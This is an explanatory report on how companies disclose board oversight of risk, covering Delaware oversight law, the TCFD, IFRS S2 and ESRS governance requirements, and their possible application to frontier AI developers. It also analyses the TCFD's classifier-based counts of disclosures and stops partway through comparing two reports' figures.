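# Board Oversight Disclosure in Climate Reporting and at Frontier AI Developers

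## Boards, management and what companies say about them

Board oversight disclosure is a company's account, to investors and the public, of how its board of directors supervises a particular risk. Climate change is the best-developed case. Since 2017, companies in many countries have described which directors oversee climate risk, how often those directors are told about it and which executives report on it. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face a similar demand because their products pose risks to people who are neither their customers nor their owners.

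### Directors and managers

The stockholders who own a large company seldom run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and supervises the executives, or management, who run the company day to day. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, calls it a fundamental principle of Delaware law that the directors, not the stockholders, manage the business. The directors owe the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care. Delaware law is the usual reference point because so many American companies incorporate there, and a company follows the corporate law of the state where it is incorporated, wherever its offices are.

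Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section, a board may manage the company itself or have others manage it under the board's direction. Large companies do the latter, and most of their directors are part-timers with other careers. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery gave examples of acts that the board itself must authorise: mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. A product launch does not obviously belong on that list, and managers make that decision unless the board or the company's founding documents reserve it.

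Directors also depend on managers for most of what they know about the company. The Delaware Code protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. This protection is sensible, since a drug company's directors should not have to rerun its trials, but it makes the quality of a board's supervision depend heavily on what managers choose to report.

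The statute lets a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, give some of the board's powers to other people and give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect particular directors. Some AI developers have used this sort of freedom to set up unusual arrangements. Board structure can also differ outside the United States. German companies, for example, use a two-tier system, in which a supervisory board oversees a separate management board. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, uses "board" to mean only the supervisory board of the two in its *G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance* (2023).

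### Committees and independence

A board can delegate subjects such as audit, risk or safety to committees of its directors. Under Delaware law, a committee can have a single director and may exercise any of the full board's powers that the board's resolution or the company's bylaws give it. But it may not change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute requires stockholders to vote on.

A committee's name is a poor guide to its power. One company's safety committee might have the authority to hold back a product, while another's is briefed twice a year and can only raise concerns with the full board. Each committee's powers depend on the resolution or charter that set it up. Executives also form their own committees, often with similar names, which answer to the chief executive.

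A director is independent when no tie to the company's managers or controlling owners is strong enough to bias the director's judgement about them. Stock exchanges apply checklists to listed companies, while Delaware courts consider the whole relationship. For example, a lower court accepted W. J. Rankin, a director of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries, as independent. He had retired from the company and had opposed the chief executive, Paul Kruse, in a board vote. According to Midpage's case summary, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court found reason to doubt his independence because he had spent decades at Blue Bell, the Kruse family had promoted him, and a community fundraising campaign had ended with his name on a building.

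Rankin's status decided whether part of a lawsuit could go ahead. The power to sue on a company's behalf normally belongs to its board, and a stockholder who wants to bring such a suit without first asking the directors must show that at least half of them could not judge the request impartially. The lower court had found that the plaintiff fell one director short of that threshold. In company reports, then, "non-management director" and "independent director" do not mean the same thing. Rankin was plainly a non-management director after he retired, but that alone did not make him independent.

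### The duty of oversight

Delaware courts rarely hold directors liable for decisions that turn out badly. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes the business judgment rule as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. Under the rule, a judge considers whether the directors decided in good faith and by a rational process, not whether the decision was right. The Court of Chancery has written that a decision a judge thinks "stupid" or even "egregious" gives no ground for liability if the process was sound.

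Directors are harder to judge when they decided nothing because they did not know about a problem. Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branch operations. Federal investigators accused it of paying doctors for referring patients. It pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud and paid about $250 million to governments and private insurers. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to monitor the company. The parties settled, and Chancellor William Allen had to decide whether the terms were fair, which meant estimating the strength of the stockholders' claim.

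A 1963 Delaware ruling was an obstacle for the stockholders. It held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to set up a "corporate system of espionage" against their own staff. Allen read it narrowly. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to assure themselves that the company has an information and reporting system adequate to bring them timely and accurate news of its legal compliance and business performance. He left the level of detail to their judgement. He set the bar for liability very high, at a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt at all to see that a reporting system exists. He thought a lower bar would scare qualified people away from boards.

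Caremark's directors had an internal audit plan, a committee that reviewed an outside auditor's report, and lawyers who told them that the contracts with doctors were lawful. Chancellor Allen called the claims against them "extremely weak" and approved the settlement. Under it, the company promised a compliance committee of four directors, including two from outside management, that would meet at least four times a year and report to the full board twice a year. Allen considered the settlement a "very modest" benefit because the company already had a working committee. Most governance disclosures also describe a committee's size, membership, meeting frequency and reporting line.

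The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard for director oversight claims in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). According to a review of the case law by McLaughlin and McGovern (2020), a stockholder can now claim either that the directors put no reporting system in place at all or that they had one and consciously ignored it.

For years such claims almost always failed. Lawyers now cite the Blue Bell case, the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), as the exception. In early 2015 a listeria outbreak forced Blue Bell to recall all its products, shut all its plants and lay off over a third of its workforce. Foley & Lardner recounted in *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors of Food and Beverage Companies* that three people died. The firm also noted that Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty does not depend on a stock-market listing.

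The directors argued that Blue Bell did have systems. It had sanitation manuals, outside testers and auditors, it followed food regulations, and managers kept the board informed about operations. The lower court agreed that the plaintiff was only complaining about how well the systems had worked. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, as Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) reported. All of those arrangements belonged to management. The board had no food-safety committee and no protocol that brought it regular food-safety reports. Managers had received tests that found listeria in some plants, yet the minutes showed "no board-level discussion" of them, in the opinion's words as quoted by Skadden. The court held that directors have wide freedom to design a system that suits their industry, but must try to have one at board level. It described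 food safety as "essential and mission critical" to a company that makes ice cream, a phrase that Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (2019) highlighted and that is still used.

The court was deciding whether the complaint could proceed, so it took the plaintiff's allegations as true and did not find that the directors had breached their duty. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stressed that the facts were unusual and noted that an oversight claim remains about the hardest in corporate law to win.

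Dangerous capabilities could be to an AI developer what listeria was to Blue Bell, and a board that never received a report on them would look uncomfortably like Blue Bell's. It is less clear that the law would treat the two boards alike. Blue Bell and Caremark both worked in regulated trades, and Allen tied liability to losses from breaking "applicable legal standards". Rules written specifically for AI models are newer and less extensive than food or health-care law, so a stockholder might struggle to name a rule that an AI developer's board had failed to monitor.

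### Why outsiders rarely see the minutes

Jack Marchand, the stockholder who sued, could show what Blue Bell's directors had not discussed because his lawyers had the minutes. Delaware requires an officer to record the proceedings of board meetings in a book, but the same provision does not require anyone to publish it. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* (2019) explained that Marchand got his documents with a demand under Section 220, the part of the Delaware statute that lets a stockholder inspect a company's books and records.

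Only stockholders have the right to see these records, and they have to ask for them and sometimes fight for them. Customers, journalists, neighbours of the factory and employees don't have that right unless they own stock. A lawsuit doesn't make everything public either. The public copy of the directors' brief in the case, *Appellees' Answering Brief*, by Dudderar and Dunkelberger, is labelled "Redacted Public Version".

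Companies keep board papers confidential because they contain legal advice and plans useful to competitors, and because directors probably speak more freely in private. *Marchand* gave companies another reason when the court treated what the minutes left out as evidence against the directors. Company lawyers probably now write minutes with future lawsuits in mind, in which case even the minutes would give a somewhat selective account of the meeting.

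### Governance disclosure and the TCFD

Outsiders see a company's governance disclosure, its published account of who directs it and how, rather than its board minutes. The disclosure names the directors, lists the committees and their subjects, and may describe how managers keep the board informed. Companies publish it in annual reports, in the proxy statements that American companies send to stockholders before a vote, in sustainability reports and on their websites. The OECD principles call for timely and accurate disclosure of all material matters about a company, including its finances, ownership and governance. Many countries also have a corporate governance code that applies on a "comply or explain" basis, under which a company either follows a recommendation or publishes its reason for departing from it.

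These disclosures are meant for investors, who want to know whether somebody competent is watching over their money. Lenders, regulators, journalists and academics also read them, and academics often count things in them. The company writes the account, and nobody outside can easily check it. The safest text to write is boilerplate, standard wording that would be true of almost any company. Blue Bell, for example, could easily have written in 2014 that its board took a risk seriously and received regular updates.

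Climate reporting was the most ambitious attempt to improve what companies disclose about a single risk. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in 2015, and the task force published its recommendations in 2017. They fall into four pillars: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Under the governance pillar, the TCFD recommended that companies describe the board's oversight of climate risk and management's part in handling it. It sought specific, verifiable information that was comparable between companies and could go in their mainstream financial filings, but it had no power to compel companies to provide it. The TCFD disbanded in October 2023, after the International Sustainability Standards Board had issued standards that took over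 its work. The Financial Stability Board's *Progress Report on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2023) records the handover and describes the new standards as focused on the needs of investors and financial markets.

Governance is the easiest of the four pillars to apply to other subjects. Emissions metrics are specific to climate, but one can ask the governance questions about almost any risk by changing a single word.

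### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The relevant ones here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to listed groups that have published annual reports for more than a decade, while OpenAI and Anthropic developed under private ownership, where companies have to disclose much less to the public.

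Such a company makes two kinds of decision that have no close parallel at an ice cream maker. One concerns the training run, the long and expensive computation on thousands of specialised chips in which a model acquires its abilities. The other concerns release, when the company lets customers use the model or publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights that strangers have copied. In both kinds of decision, the company has to act on a danger early, and doing so costs a great deal of money and gives rivals time to catch up.

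Because of that cost, it matters who holds decision authority, meaning the formal power to approve, delay or stop the training or release of a model. Managers feel commercial pressure most directly, and by default they make the decision. A board can reserve the decision for itself, delegate it to a committee, or only be told afterwards. A committee that meets once a quarter has little influence over a launch that managers schedule between two meetings, unless a rule requires them to wait. Outsiders can't see any of this unless the company describes it. The people with the largest stake in who decides may own no shares, which fits poorly with a tradition of disclosure that developed to serve investors.

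If frontier AI developers answered the same questions about AI that the TCFD has other companies answer about climate, their answers could resemble the Caremark settlement, with a committee, a headcount and a number of meetings. The developers could also name the person or body able to hold back a finished model when the chief executive wants to release it, which outsiders cannot work out from a list of directors.

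## The TCFD's two governance questions and the standards that replaced them

The TCFD's governance pillar asks organizations to describe the board's oversight of climate-related risks and opportunities, and management's role in assessing and managing them. Each request is so brief that one vague sentence could satisfy it, so the task force also published guidance on what a description might cover. The last version, *Implementing the Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2021), revised the advice on emissions, targets and financial effects but not on governance, so the guidance below dates from 2017.

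In its guidance, the task force wrote that companies "should provide" certain information on strategy, but only that they "should consider including" information on governance. The IFRS Foundation, the non-profit body to which the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) belongs, also points out in its *Comparison IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures with the TCFD recommendations* (2023) that the guidance was not part of the formal recommendations. A company could therefore skip every item on the governance list and still claim, with some justification, to have followed the recommendation.

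The TCFD wanted companies to describe their governance and risk management in the annual financial filing whether or not the information was material, meaning important enough to affect investors' decisions. For the most part, it wanted strategy, metrics and targets there only when they were material. The task force reasoned that climate risk affects nearly every industry, that investors cannot avoid it by diversifying, and that many of them want to know how a company manages the risk before they interpret its results. Under the recommendations, a company whose managers think climate is irrelevant to the business should still describe who on the board considers the issue.

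### What companies should describe about the board

The guidance on the board first covers how the board or its committees learn about climate issues, and how often. A full answer names the committee and the executive who briefs it, and states what the briefings cover and how many took place during the year. The schedule of meetings and reports in the Caremark settlement would supply much of this information. A statement that the board receives "regular updates" is uninformative, because "regular" could mean monthly or yearly, and without a number nobody can later show that the statement was false.

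The TCFD also suggested that companies state whether the board considers climate when it reviews strategy, major plans of action, risk policies, annual budgets and business plans, when it sets performance objectives and monitors results, and when it oversees major capital spending, acquisitions and sales of businesses. These are decisions in which a board's view of climate would cost or save money. But a company can copy this list, put "our board considers climate-related issues when" in front, and publish a paragraph that would be true even if one director had raised the subject only once.

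A better answer ties the claim to a decision. A hypothetical steelmaker might report that its board compared relining a blast furnace with building an electric one, and give the future carbon price the managers assumed and the option the board chose. Real answers vary. *Governance disclosures*, an unsigned collection of notes on how Nordic companies reported under the EU standard, records that the chemicals company Kemira described the matters its board had considered. Fiskars, which makes scissors and tableware, referred to a strategy from 2022 when it described board oversight. The collection has only a line or two on each company, which is enough to show the kinds of answer companies give but not to judge how good Kemira's was.

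The last disclosure about the board is how it monitors progress against climate goals and targets. Readers can partly check this, because a company that follows the metrics and targets pillar publishes its targets and emissions elsewhere in the report. If emissions have risen for three years against a target to cut them, a useful governance section would explain when the board learned of this and what it asked managers to do. If the company instead repeats last year's sentence about the board overseeing progress towards net zero, the board may not be monitoring progress closely.

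### What companies should describe about management

For management, the TCFD listed four things for companies to consider disclosing: whether they have given climate responsibilities to particular positions or committees, the organisational structure, how managers learn about climate issues, and how they monitor them. Companies that have assigned responsibilities should also consider stating whether the people in charge report to the board or one of its committees, and whether their job covers assessing climate risk, managing it, or both.

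The distinction between assessing and managing is easy to overlook. A head of sustainability may assess flood risk at the company's factories very well but have no say over where the next factory is built. A full answer would therefore include the person's job title, the number of reporting levels between them and the chief executive, and the decisions they can make or block. A company gives an empty answer if it mentions a "cross-functional working group" without saying who runs it, whether it has a budget or what happens to its advice.

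How managers learn about climate issues limits what they can tell the board. If their only source is a consultant's report each spring, a board briefed four times a year will get new information only once a year. A company could describe the data its plants send in, who compiles it and who tracks new laws.

Some companies answer both requests with an index. The *TCFD Index* of voestalpine, an Austrian steel group, reprints the requests and lists codes beside them, C1.1b for the board and C1.2 and C1.2a for management. The codes refer to the company's 2021 answers to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental information from companies by questionnaire. The *TCFD annex* of OMV Petrom, a Romanian oil and gas company, also restates the requests, and points to a section on the governance of risk management in the company's annual report.

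An index may lead to a full answer, so it is not necessarily an evasion, but the reader has to find a second document. In voestalpine's case that document is a questionnaire, whereas the task force had wanted governance information in the annual financial filing, where a company's auditors and lawyers usually take more care. OMV Petrom's pointer stays inside the annual report, but it directs readers looking for information about the board to a section on risk management.

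### What IFRS S2 added

*IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures*, which the ISSB issued in June 2023, sets out its governance requirements in paragraphs 5 to 7. It uses "shall disclose" where the TCFD used "should consider". A company must identify the body or individual responsible for overseeing climate risk and disclose how, and how often, that body or individual receives information about it. The IFRS Foundation describes the requirements as "broadly consistent" with the TCFD's two governance disclosures and more detailed in places.

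The ISSB's requirements are more detailed than the TCFD's. For example, companies have to disclose how climate responsibilities appear in the terms of reference, mandates, role descriptions and other policies that apply to the overseeing body. This is an improvement on giving only a committee's name. The best answer would quote the charter, so that readers could see whether the committee approves the climate plan, recommends it to the full board or merely reviews it. A company would be giving a poor answer if it said only that the committee's remit includes sustainability matters. The ISSB does not require companies to publish the charter.

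Companies must also disclose how the overseeing body determines whether it has, or will develop, the skills to oversee the company's climate strategy. A company can do this without naming any director with climate expertise. A thorough company would explain who carried out the assessment, what criteria they used, what gap they found and how the board plans to fill it. Netcompany, a Danish IT firm, gave a franker answer under the similar EU requirement. According to *Governance disclosures*, it disclosed that its board can rely on management for sustainability expertise. That may be sensible at an IT firm, but it means that the directors depend on the people they supervise for this expertise.

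The ISSB also added a requirement that a company say whether its board considered trade-offs when taking climate into account in overseeing strategy, major transactions and risk management. This comes closer than anything in the TCFD's list to the hard part of a director's job. Closing a coal plant early, for example, reduces one risk but costs money and eliminates jobs, and a company that took the requirement seriously would name what it gave up. But a company has to say only whether its board considered trade-offs, so it can answer yes without describing them.

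The TCFD dealt with pay under metrics and targets. As *TCFD Recommendations and Guidance for All Sectors* summarises the earlier guidance, companies were to consider whether and how they built climate performance into their pay policies. The ISSB gave pay more prominence by making it part of the board's work too. When a company describes how its board sets and monitors climate targets, it must say whether and how related performance metrics feature in pay. A separate requirement, under metrics, covers the percentage of executive pay linked to climate.

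The website of CGMA, a professional qualification for management accountants, describes climate-linked pay policies as a source of insight into governance, oversight and accountability. One reason to agree is that pay policies produce figures that somebody on the board has to approve. In an invented example, an informative disclosure might be that a tenth of the chief executive's bonus depended on cutting emissions from the company's own plants by 5%, and that the company paid out half of that part because it cut them by only 3%. It would be uninformative to disclose only that the pay committee considers sustainability among other factors. Even a precise percentage shows only how much money depends on a target, and a board can attach a large bonus to a target that managers were going to hit anyway.

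Companies must disclose whether they have delegated management's role to a specific position or committee, how they oversee that position or committee, and whether managers use controls and procedures that connect with the company's other functions.

The ISSB also dropped some of the TCFD's governance items, which the IFRS Foundation's comparison does not mention. Its governance paragraphs omit annual budgets, business plans, performance objectives and how managers themselves learn about climate issues. They also replace "major capital expenditures, acquisitions, and divestitures" with "major transactions", which does not obviously cover a company building a gas-fired plant with its own money. A company could still cover all of these under strategy or risk management, but it no longer has a list that includes the annual budget.

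IFRS S2 is also narrower in scope. It covers only climate risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect the company's prospects, and the IFRS Foundation notes that the ISSB's standards require information only if it is material. A company that concludes that climate does not matter to its business may therefore not have to disclose who reached that conclusion. The TCFD wanted governance information from such companies as well.

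The governance paragraphs could apply to subjects other than climate. The ISSB's general standard, IFRS S1, contains parallel requirements for sustainability risks of any kind. The Australian Accounting Standards Board (AASB) noted in a staff paper that the provision on targets and pay appears in both standards. Under paragraph 7, a company that oversees all its sustainability risks together should describe the arrangement once. This avoids repetition, but readers may not be able to tell how much of the board's time went to climate.

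### The EU standard before and after simplification

The European Union wrote its own European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). Their general standard, ESRS 2, contains governance disclosures for every sustainability subject that is material to a company. The EU counts a subject as material if it affects the company's finances, as the ISSB does, or if the company has serious effects on people or the environment. The standard refers to "administrative, management and supervisory bodies" so that it fits both single boards and German two-tier boards.

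The version the EU enacted in 2023 contained the most demanding governance question of these texts. Under disclosure GOV-2, companies had to state whether, by whom and how often their boards and committees were informed about material impacts, risks and opportunities. They also had to list which of these the boards and committees had dealt with during the year. The stated aim was to let readers understand whether the members "were adequately informed" and able to do their jobs. The list is hard to fill with boilerplate because it has to name specific subjects, such as flood damage.

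In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to cut back sustainability reporting, and it relied for the details on EFRAG, the association that advises it on reporting standards. EFRAG's draft removed that disclosure and reduced the number of mandatory items across the standards by 61%. EFRAG's *Comparative Table* (2025), which sets the old and new wording side by side, shows no replacement for the frequency of briefings or the list of subjects. Only the part about how boards take these matters into account in strategy, major transactions and risk management, including trade-offs, moved into another disclosure. The loss of frequency is a little odd, because lawmakers had told the Commission to prefer numbers to narrative text where it could, and frequency is one of the few governance items that a company can report as a number.

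The Commission adopted the revised standards on 3 July 2026. *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS* (2026), by the Belgian institute of company auditors (IBR-IRE), compares them with EFRAG's draft and lists thirteen changes of practical importance, none to the governance disclosures. The list leaves out purely editorial changes, so the final wording may differ slightly from the draft described here.

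Under GOV-1 in EFRAG's draft, companies would disclose the percentage of independent directors, any employee representatives, the mix of men and women, how the board judges its skills, how it oversees targets, and who is responsible for which impacts and risks. The draft defines expertise as what the governing bodies have or can access, so Netcompany's answer would still comply. The draft drops the requirement to describe managers' reporting lines to the board.

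GOV-1 also contains a requirement that the TCFD and the ISSB did not include. A company must indicate which impacts, risks and opportunities its boards address directly "without delegating key decision" to other bodies or to management. This is the closest any of these standards comes to requiring disclosure of decision authority. A mining company could answer well by stating that its full board decides on every new mine, while managers decide on water use at existing ones. However, the provision does not define a key decision, and companies answer by subject rather than by decision, so a reader could learn that the board handles climate directly without learning which decisions it makes itself.

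GOV-2 is now the disclosure on pay. Companies that link directors' or executives' pay to sustainability describe how the scheme works, the targets or metrics they use, and the proportion of variable pay that depends on them. They no longer report which level of the company approves and updates the terms. GOV-3 is a statement on due diligence, the process by which a company finds and deals with the harm it may cause. Companies must show where in the report they have described the main steps, so the statement is mostly a set of cross-references and adds little about the board.

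The Commission also widened companies' right to omit information. According to IBR-IRE, this right now covers trade secrets, classified information and information that could seriously prejudice their commercial position. Companies must mark each omission and reconsider it every year. They must also omit information that is not material, except for clearly labelled additional information, whereas EFRAG would only have allowed them to omit it.

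| Item | TCFD guidance | IFRS S2 | ESRS 2 (2023) | ESRS 2 (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the board receives information | Suggested | Required | Required | Dropped |
| Subjects the board dealt with that year | No | No | Required | Dropped |
| Climate in annual budgets | Suggested | No | No | No |
| Major transactions | Suggested | Required | Required | Required |
| Trade-offs | No | Required | Required | Required |
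| Written mandates | No | Required | Required | Required |
| How the board judges its skills | No | Required | Required | Required |
| Progress towards targets | Suggested | Required | Required | Required |
| Link to pay | Under metrics | Required | Required | Required, if a link exists |
| Key decisions the board keeps | No | No | No | Required |

### Where each one applies

The TCFD could only make recommendations, but some governments made them compulsory. BDO's *TCFD briefing* says certain companies had to report against them in the United Kingdom from 2021 and in New Zealand from 2023. In December 2024, more than a year after the task force disbanded, the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority still had an entry, the FCA's *TCFD Annex*, that pointed to the TCFD's October 2021 guidance.

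The ISSB has no power over companies either. Companies must follow IFRS S2 only where a government or regulator adopts it, though others may choose to. Australia has based its own climate standard on IFRS S2, and companies there have published their first reports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Keeping Up With ESG In Australia* (2026) notes that the regulator ASIC has published observations on sustainability reports for 31 December 2025. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put its own climate rule on hold in 2024, before companies had to comply with it. The ISSB amended IFRS S2 in December 2025, but the amendments concerned greenhouse gas emissions.

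An EU law that took effect on 18 March 2026 narrowed mandatory reporting essentially to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in revenue. The revised standards appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 September 2026 and enter into force on 10 November, according to Mondaq's *EU Finalizes Streamlined ESRS And New Voluntary Reporting Standard* (2026). They become compulsory for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027. For 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) lets companies use the old version, the revised version, or the old version with some of the new reliefs. Two companies' reports for 2026 may therefore differ on how often the board received information simply because they used different versions.

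Parent companies from outside the EU will get a separate standard if they earn more than €450 million a year in the EU and have a large enough subsidiary or branch there. Mondaq reports that EFRAG's consultation on the standard closes on 31 October 2026 and that approval should follow by summer 2027.

IBR-IRE warns that a company that follows the EU standard does not automatically comply with the ISSB's. For example, the EU no longer requires companies to report how often their boards are briefed, but a multinational that wants to claim compliance with IFRS S2 will have to keep reporting it.

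### Questions that none of the standards contains

The governance provisions in the TCFD guidance, IFRS S2 and ESRS 2 do not require a company to disclose disagreement, such as a director's vote against the climate plan or a board's decision to refuse a proposal, postpone it or overrule the chief executive. This omission fits the stated purposes of the disclosures. The TCFD wanted readers to be able to judge whether climate issues receive appropriate "board and management attention", and the ISSB wanted them to understand a company's processes, controls and procedures. A board can pay attention and follow every procedure while still approving everything management proposes.

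Even the requirements that come closest to disclosing how a board acted fall short of it. A company can report that its board considered trade-offs without revealing what it decided. The list of subjects in the old GOV-2 would have shown what reached the board, but not what the board did with it. The new provision on key decisions shows which subjects the board has reserved for itself, but a board may reserve a subject for years without ever disagreeing with management about it.

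There are decent reasons for the gap. Publishing refusals could expose plans to competitors, and directors might stop voicing objections if they expected to read about them in the annual report. A count of rejected proposals would also mislead. Executives who sense opposition usually withdraw or rewrite a proposal before a vote, so the count could be zero whether the board was timid or formidable. Companies are already free to publish a short account of one proposal that changed because directors objected. These concerns would apply less to such an account if it appeared a year or two later and left out the commercial details.

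A board's power to refuse is easier to disclose than its use of that power, because the power is set out in a document the company already has. But no item in the three texts explicitly covers whether the board or a committee can block a decision. Under IFRS S2 and ESRS 2, a company would disclose this in its description of written mandates if it reported whether its committee "approves" or only "reviews" decisions.

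## How many companies described board oversight, and how it was counted

The TCFD could not require companies to make its two recommended governance disclosures, but it counted how many did. For each of its six annual status reports, it used software to search company reports for text that appeared to match its eleven recommended disclosures. The task force estimated that the same work would have taken human readers thousands of hours.

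The TCFD's *2023 Status Report* (2023) contains the last count, which covered more than 19,000 reports that 1,365 large companies published for fiscal years 2020 to 2022. The share of companies that described their board's oversight of climate issues rose from 39% in 2020 to 56% in 2021 and 64% in 2022. Of the eleven items, only the description of climate risks and opportunities grew faster, by 26 percentage points compared with 25 for board oversight. The share describing management's role rose from 23% to 44% over the same period.

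In 2022 only 11% of companies described how resilient their strategy was under different climate scenarios, up from 4% in 2020. At least 53% of the sample described board oversight but not resilience. The guidance had suggested that boards consider climate when they review strategy, so a board that does this has presumably seen some analysis of resilience. The TCFD thought difficulty might explain the 11% figure, since nearly 90% of the more than 200 companies it had surveyed a year earlier rated the resilience disclosure somewhat or very difficult.

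A company counted as describing board oversight whichever document contained the description. Across the eleven items, companies were four times as likely to put the information in a sustainability or annual report as in a financial filing, down from eight times in 2020. The task force wanted governance information in the financial filing, so the 64% figure overstates how many companies followed the recommendation as written.

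### Size, region and industry

Large companies made these disclosures much more often than small ones. Among companies with a market value above $12.3 billion, 80% described board oversight and 60% described management's role. Among those below $3.2 billion, the figures were 49% and 27%. Large companies can afford staff to write these reports, and regulators and investors press them harder to do so. They also publish more text, which matters because of how the software counted.

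The table gives the shares for fiscal 2022. The "wider sample" is a group of 3,110 companies, including smaller ones, that the task force reviewed for that year only.

| Group | Board oversight, large companies | Management's role, large companies | Board oversight, wider sample | Management's role, wider sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76% | 57% | 58% | 38% |
| Materials and buildings | 71% | 46% | 61% | 35% |
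| Transportation | 70% | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Insurance | 65% | 44% | 43% | 28% |
| Consumer goods | 58% | 32% | 35% | 19% |
| Banking | 57% | 40% | 41% | 28% |
| Agriculture, food and forest products | 57% | 39% | 31% | 19% |
| Technology and media | 43% | 32% | 19% | 13% |
| Europe | 71% | 60% | 55% | 47% |
| North America | 65% | 42% | 44% | 25% |
| Asia Pacific | 62% | 33% | 37% | 18% |
| Latin America | 53% | 34% | 34% | 20% |
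| Middle East and Africa | 45% | 22% | 22% | 10% |

Technology and media companies came last, although their figure for board oversight had risen from 11% in 2020. The TCFD suggested that this may be because climate change affects them less than it affects, say, energy companies. That would be a fair reason to omit scenario analysis, but not governance, which the task force had wanted every company to disclose. The category covers 91 interactive media and hardware companies, so it is the closest in the sample to the listed groups behind Google and Meta.

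In every industry and region, more companies described the board's role than management's. Among the large companies, the gap was widest in Asia Pacific, at 29 percentage points, and narrowest in Europe and in technology and media, at 11 points each. This may be because a company can describe its board's role by naming a committee, but to describe management's role it has to say who does the work and what they can decide.

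In the wider sample, weighting the regional figures by number of companies gives about 42% for board oversight and 26% for management's role. These are better estimates of how many companies described their oversight than 64% and 44%, but they still exclude companies that do not report in English, because the software could not process other languages.

The main sample also became more selective over time. The TCFD (2022) had drawn it two years earlier from 4,446 companies: banks with at least $10 billion in assets, insurers with at least $1 billion, and other companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. It removed those without English-language reports, or without annual reports for each of the three years under review, which left 1,701. In later years it dropped companies that had ceased to exist or lacked reports in English, leaving 1,651, then 1,434, then 1,365. Companies that publish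 in English every year probably report better than those that dropped out. Nearly half of the final sample was North American and only 38 companies were Latin American, so a single company could move the Latin American figure by almost three percentage points.

### How the software labelled a report

A team at Bloomberg L.P., the financial data company founded by the task force's chair, Michael Bloomberg, developed the software for the 2023 report. Its main component was a text classifier, a program that learns to sort passages into categories by training on examples that people have already sorted. The classifier was based on RoBERTa, a language model that represents a word according to its context, so it represents "cement" differently in "emissions per ton cement" and "cement our approach".

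A panel of experts defined each of the eleven disclosures and taught annotators to apply the definitions to passages from company reports. The annotators then labelled a large sample to train the model, and experts checked their work. The TCFD did not include the definitions in its account of the training.

To count the disclosures, a separate model divided the reports into millions of paragraphs and tables. A filter kept those with certain keywords and phrases, such as "Board of Directors also oversees climate-related issues". The classifier then labelled each remaining passage as matching or not matching each disclosure. A company counted as disclosing an item if the classifier labelled at least one paragraph in any of its reports for the year as matching it.

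The phrase in the filter gives almost no detail about governance, yet a passage containing it would reach the classifier. Whether the classifier accepted it depended on what the annotators had learned to accept. The 64% would reflect a fairly demanding standard if they required a committee's name or a number of meetings, but it would mostly count companies that had written one sentence if they accepted any claim that the board oversees climate.

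The team tested the classifier on passages that the annotators had labelled and reported an F1 score for each disclosure. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Precision, *P*, is the proportion of passages the classifier accepts that actually match, and recall, *R*, is the proportion of matching passages that it finds. The F1 score for board oversight was 0.85. Because the team had tuned the model to make precision and recall equal, each was also about 0.85. By the annotators' standard, roughly one in seven of the passages the classifier accepted were wrong, and it missed roughly one in seven of those it should have accepted.

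The annotators scored 0.88 against the experts on board oversight, so even trained people do not fully agree on what counts as describing it. The model was nearly as consistent as the annotators. The board figure is among the more dependable ones in the report because governance was one of the easier subjects. For the effect of climate on a company's business, the annotators scored 0.53 and the model 0.38.

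The classifier's F1 score for passages does not measure its accuracy for companies, because one accepted paragraph was enough to count a company. Assuming independent errors, a classifier that misses 15% of genuine passages on board oversight would miss all three in a company's reports less than 1% of the time. If it also wrongly accepted 2% of passages that come close, it would accept at least one of twenty such passages about a third of the time, even if the company had no genuine ones. The 2% is only illustrative, since the F1 score does not give this rate, but the counting rule tends to add companies that should not be counted, especially those that publish more. Longer reports could therefore account for some of the difference between large and small companies, and some of the growth since 2020.

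### Two sets of figures for the same years

The TCFD's 2022 status report gave much lower figures than its 2023 report. For fiscal 2021, the 2022 report found that 29% of 1,434 companies described board oversight, while the 2023 report gives 56%. The 2022 report also found that 22% described management's role, and it called governance the least disclosed of the TCFD's four pillars.

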